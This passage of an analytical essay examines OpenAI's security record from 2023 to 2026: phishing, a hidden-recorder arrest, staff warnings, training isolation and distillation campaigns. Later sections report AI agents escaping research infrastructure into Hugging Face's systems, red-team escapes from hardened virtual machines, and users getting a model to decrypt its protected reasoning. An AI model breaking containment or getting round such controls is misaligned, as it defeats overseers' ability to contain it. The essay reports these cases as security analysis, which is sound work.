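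The second reason is open to question. Even if the executives were right about who the hacker was, the incident showed that someone without a government's resources could get in, and a foreign intelligence service could presumably have done the same. That breach might also have been harder to notice. RAND reported that skilled attackers usually go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said most major state operations they knew of had never become public.

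Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, drew a similar conclusion at the time. After the break-in he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but he thought the dismissal was politically motivated.

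OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. She added that it disagreed with "many of the claims he has since made about our work". In The Star's version of the story, she does not explain which security claims the company disputed or why.

The Star also carried two remarks that Knight made to the Times, the first about foreign staff. The story noted that the law prevents OpenAI from turning people away because of their nationality, and that policy researchers thought excluding foreign talent could slow American progress in AI. "We need the best and brightest minds working on this technology," Knight said. "It comes with some risks, and we need to figure those out."

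In his second remark, he said OpenAI had "started investing in security years before ChatGPT" and was trying "to understand the risks and stay ahead of them" and to "deepen our resilience".

Neither remark answers much of Aschenbrenner's complaint. The first is a reasonable defence of open hiring, and Knight was frank about the risk, but he gave no example of how the company dealt with it. Aschenbrenner was concerned with what would happen if foreign agents got inside, and a lab can hire widely while still limiting what each employee can access. In the second remark, Knight said when OpenAI began to invest in security, but he didn't show that it had invested enough. The break-in came a few months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so those years of investment had not kept the hacker out of the messaging systems, though they may have helped keep him away from the models. Knight may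 also have said more in the interview, since the newspaper chose which of his words to print.

The June account of OpenAI's research infrastructure is a better reply because it describes specific controls that would hinder a spy. However, it dates from more than a year after the break-in, so it can't show what was in place when Aschenbrenner wrote his memo. The controls also centre on research systems, while the hacker took information from conversations between staff. None of the six measures from May was designed mainly to protect those conversations. RAND's study also left out such information, partly because a model's design is so much smaller than its weights that an engineer can memorise it and take it out that way. The warnings from OpenAI staff that became public in 2026 also concerned this kind of technical knowledge.

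### The SweetSpecter emails

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), published in October, describes an example of the attackers OpenAI had warned about in May. A suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter tried and failed to break into OpenAI employees' computers. The group had been known since 2023 for targeting political organisations in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. OpenAI understood this to be the first time anyone had publicly identified an American AI company as one of the group's targets.

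The attack was spear phishing, which uses messages to trick chosen people into opening something harmful. The group posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip", which contained a Windows shortcut. Opening the shortcut would have displayed a document listing what looked like ChatGPT error messages while installing a program called SugarGh0st RAT in the background. That program would have let the group run commands on the computer, take screenshots and copy data.

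OpenAI learned of the emails in May 2024, the month of its post on secure infrastructure, when a source it considered credible said the group was writing to staff at their work and personal addresses. The company contacted the employees it thought the group had targeted and found that its existing controls had kept the emails out of their work accounts. It later stated more broadly that the emails had never reached employees' inboxes. But a company's filters do not normally cover personal accounts, and OpenAI did not explain how it knew what had happened to emails sent to them.

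During the investigation, OpenAI also found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the attackers. Their users had asked about known software flaws, ways to break into a car maker's systems, and file names that would keep email attachments from being blocked. OpenAI banned the accounts and concluded that the group could have found the same information elsewhere. Its security staff used ChatGPT to translate, sort and summarise the conversations, a small example of the AI-assisted defence Knight had recommended in June.

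In *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, Fiegerman (2024) reported that the disclosure had revived concerns about Chinese theft of American AI secrets. He noted that prosecutors had charged a former Google engineer in March with stealing such secrets for a Chinese firm, and that China's government had repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking. OpenAI said the group was probably based in China, which does not establish that the government ran it.

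OpenAI also did not say what the group was looking for. Even if an employee had opened the attachment, the June rules would have required several people to approve the group's access to the weights, and the group could have sent the files only to an approved destination. Reading that employee's messages would have been much easier, and the 2023 hacker had taken details from employees' messages.

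## How the proposals fared, late 2024 to December 2026

### Policy papers and tighter secrecy

In late 2024 OpenAI presented parts of the May post to the US government. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, had asked for comments on the growth and security of data centres. OpenAI's *Response to NTIA Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth* cites a company paper from October 2024, when Knight was still one of OpenAI's security leaders. However, Benjamin Schwartz, who worked on infrastructure policy, signed the response, which does not mention Knight.

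Most of the response is about electricity, permits and jobs. Its two pages on security cover tenant isolation, two-person rules, limits on storage devices and the destruction of data, much as the May post had. In May OpenAI had asked the industry for stricter protection, but it now told NTIA that operators already "implement" such measures, which gave the agency little reason to demand more. The exception was confidential computing, which OpenAI still considered promising but immature. It wanted the government to encourage the technology and recommended building data centres so that they could adopt it later.

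OpenAI also warned about the systems that run the building, such as cooling, power and door controls. A hacker who took over the door controls could let an accomplice past the guards. The company favoured giving each customer separate hardware.

The next policy paper, which OpenAI published unsigned in 2025, set out security terms for data centres abroad under OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with foreign governments. The paper links to the May 2024 post. In it, OpenAI promised "hardware-backed security" and defences against insiders, and said nobody would get access to its models or internal systems without its direct approval. OpenAI also planned to use its own models to help oversee the people who had access. "Hardware-backed security" may mean confidential computing, but the paper doesn't name the technology, set a security level or commit OpenAI to an outside audit.

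The most useful commitment in the 2025 paper was to assess the risks before each deployment of a new model, because some advanced models might be unsuitable for some locations. Weights can't be stolen from a data centre that never received them. In May 2024 OpenAI had stressed that weights must be available to be useful, but under the 2025 paper they need not be available everywhere.

In *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, Zafar cites a 2025 report by The Information that OpenAI had dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, which guarded against threats from its own staff. OpenAI confirmed the changes to the team, explaining that it faced a wider set of threats as it grew. Zafar doesn't say how many people were dismissed or what the new threats were, so the report is poor evidence of whether protection became weaker or stronger.

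SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises the secrecy measures that the Financial Times described that July. Under a system called "tenting", only employees admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI used fingerprint scans for sensitive laboratories, blocked unapproved internet connections from internal systems, and cut some systems off from outside networks altogether. SiliconANGLE called those systems "air-gapped", the word OpenAI had avoided.

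Tenting addressed the spread of technical knowledge among staff, a weakness the six measures largely did not cover. It also made work harder. One person told the Financial Times that at first "you either had everything or nothing", though access later became more selective. OpenAI had already used tenting for its o1 model in 2024, while Knight was still a security leader, but none of these reports credits or blames him for it.

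According to SiliconANGLE, the changes sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. Most of the changes would not prevent that kind of training. Fingerprint scans and information tents can keep a spy away from research, but a company needs only accounts to collect ChatGPT's answers.

### Aardvark and Knight's departure

As a product executive, Knight led Aardvark, an AI agent that reads code for flaws, writes tests to check them and proposes repairs. Shortly before he resigned in January 2026, he discussed it on *The AI That Found A Bug In The World’s Most Audited Code*, an episode of the AI + a16z podcast. The title refers to a flaw that Aardvark had found in OpenSSH, the program many administrators use to log in to remote servers. The episode notes list nation-state attackers among the topics, but the discussion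 was about how Aardvark might help maintainers defend open-source software against them, not how a lab should protect its weights. Aardvark's work is still relevant to lab security, because labs also depend on open-source software and a hidden flaw in it could let a spy in. Storyboard18 reported that when Knight resigned, he told colleagues the launch of Aardvark made it a good time to go. He seems to have said nothing in public about lab security since.

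### The recorder in the conference room

More than eight months after Knight left, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recorder. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the charge as using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has not been convicted, and his defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

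The engineer had joined in July 2025. According to the complaint, on about 30 September 2026 staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research and dealings with governments. The engineer had no authority to use it, but cameras had recorded him near it on several dates. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds the allegations that on 5 October he entered the room and appeared to look behind the television, and that security staff found a similar recorder that day in a bag with his wallet and identity card.

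According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the engineer allegedly used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. Officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security, but the charge is eavesdropping, not espionage.

Almost none of the measures OpenAI proposed in May 2024 would stop someone from recording speech and carrying the recording out in a pocket. Encrypting weights and limiting outgoing data would not prevent this. An hour of compressed speech takes up roughly 7 megabytes, while the example model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, about 140,000 times as much.

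Lacsina writes in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* that OpenAI reported the discovery to the FBI and dismissed the engineer. That was a better response than in 2023, when executives did not tell law enforcement about the break-in.

The case also bears on Knight's 2024 remark that AI needs the best minds and that hiring them "comes with some risks". If prosecutors prove their allegations, it will be an example of that risk. It can't show how common such cases are, and it is a weak argument for choosing staff by nationality, which the law forbids anyway. A foreign intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an American too. The lawful alternative is to restrict and monitor all employees alike. On the prosecutors' account, OpenAI did this with mixed success, since someone got into the room and planted a recorder behind the television, but staff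 found it quickly. The quick discovery is much more reassuring if it came from a routine search than if it happened by chance.

Knight did not say in his remark how to manage the risk, and the case makes that omission look more serious. The case is weak evidence about his own work, because he had moved to products by about the time the engineer joined, and no published account links him to the hiring or to the security of the room.

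### Staff warnings and the shift in priorities

Some former employees told Reuters the recorder did not surprise them. The report, which AsiaOne published in November, drew on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said employees had been raising warnings for years, including to top leaders and the board. Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, similarly wrote that AI leaders in general "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

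The most specific complaint was about the single repository that held most of OpenAI's code. Its size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it for them. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on the messaging service Slack. It has since restricted access to sensitive work.

OpenAI replied that the repository does not hold the weights, but the complaint was mainly about knowledge of how the company builds its models. Spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and nation-states, and that its recent actions showed the programme was working.

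In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. The move suggests that OpenAI saw a substantial gap in its security. Some of the earlier warnings date from Knight's years as head of security, but the people who described them blamed management's priorities rather than him in particular. Their accounts don't establish what he asked for or what the company refused.

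Labs have also borrowed methods from intelligence agencies. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times report from November 2026, described these measures:

| Company | Reported defences against espionage |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Recruits from the CIA; a former FBI agent as head of corporate security since August 2025; turnstiles, "tented spaces" and separate areas for public and private meetings |
| Anthropic | Former intelligence staff in roles that watch for internal risks; strict vetting and access controls; an advisory council that includes a former CIA deputy director |
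| Meta | A separate building for its Superintelligence Lab, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit |

Anthropic told investors that it had been targeted by "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more. It also warned that states or competitors could pressure staff after they joined. Vetting can catch false applicants but does little to protect against an honest employee being threatened later, so monitoring and narrow access remain necessary after hiring. The emphasis has moved from machines towards people since the May 2024 proposals. The evidence comes mostly from the companies and unnamed sources, and it shows which measures the companies have introduced but not how many spies they have stopped.

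### Training without the internet

OpenAI eventually adopted strict network isolation, but to contain its own models. In mid-2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke through the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described stronger barriers between risky research programs and the internet, designed so that breaking into one program or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet.

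In October OpenAI went further and said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* confirmed on 18 November that frontier training has no live internet access, listing this under containing models during research. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's monitoring automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate control can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

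Such isolation probably also makes theft harder, because a hacker who takes over a training program can't use the internet, the simplest way to send the weights out. But researchers and administrators still need to reach the machines, and OpenAI must eventually copy a finished model to the systems that serve customers. A spy with an administrator's credentials could use those routes without giving the model an internet connection. "No live internet access" during training is therefore a narrower claim than the one OpenAI made in 2024 for its ideal system, which would keep attackers out and prevent data from leaving.

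OpenAI's tests show how hard even the narrower goal is. The company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports findings that include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. These findings support OpenAI's 2024 complaint that "airgap" is too vague a word, since an engineer can unplug the obvious connection and still leave others that nobody has thought of. The testing also helps against spies, because a human attacker may be able to use the same paths a model finds.

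OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20 percent. In 2024 it was unclear how much inconvenience researchers would accept to isolate unreleased models. By 2026 the company had accepted a lot, though in response to a danger that was not the subject of the May post.

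Two employees had also warned of that danger earlier. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which they told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. This problem and the one with the code repository needed separate fixes, since restricting what staff can read would not have contained a model and monitoring models would not have kept a spy out of the repository.

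Knight's case for using AI in defence has held up better than his caution in 2024 about the models' faults. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that by August 2026 AI was assessing almost all the company's security alerts before a human saw them. OpenAI was also using models to search its own systems for routes an attacker could take. Humans remained responsible for the most important decisions. But Brockman warned that attackers were getting similar help, because openly available models were only a few months behind the best ones at hacking. Better detection may therefore not increase safety if attacks improve just as fast.

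### Copying ability without the weights

Distillation bypasses weight security entirely because it doesn't require access to the weights. A rival opens accounts with a lab, sends the lab's model many questions, and uses the answers to train its own model to produce similar ones. The answers are more useful if they include the reasoning the model produces before it replies, because the rival's model can then learn the steps as well as the result. OpenAI therefore keeps the full reasoning from users.

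In the summer of 2026 a group of users found a way to read encrypted reasoning from OpenAI's models. They copied it from one conversation into another, then asked the model to decrypt it and write it out in plain text (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, OpenAI stressed that nobody had broken its encryption or got into a database. The model could already read the encrypted text, and the users got it to do so for them. OpenAI had made much the same point about encrypted weights in 2024.

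The campaign began slowly on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, so a limit on each account would hardly have slowed them. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users. To catch such a campaign, a lab has to notice the pattern across accounts, which is a different task from monitoring a network for a terabyte of data leaving it.

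OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, but it published no evidence and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. The claim is plausible, given earlier accusations against the company, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic has been more open about its methods. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes similar campaigns to particular labs based on internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies.

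Those campaigns were larger. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as eSecurityPlanet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* recounts. That September, China's commerce ministry rejected the US government's accusations as baseless and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. Distillation is indeed common, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but the dispute is over distilling someone else's model through false accounts and against the owner's terms.

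OpenAI banned the accounts it had identified and fixed the flaw that let users decrypt reasoning from another conversation. In November it published test results, which 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). The attacks OpenAI tried extracted reasoning 54.0 percent of the time on average from GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2 percent of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. Protecting the reasoning doesn't stop a rival from training on ordinary answers, which OpenAI has to show its customers.

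A distilled copy is still worth less to a thief than stolen weights, which provide the original model at once. To make a copy, the rival needs a capable model to start from and has to pay for more training, and the result may lack abilities that the rival's questions did not cover. But for a lab that already has chips and researchers and wants to catch up, distilling a model through thousands of accounts may be cheaper and safer than breaking into a data centre, and confidential computing would not stop it.
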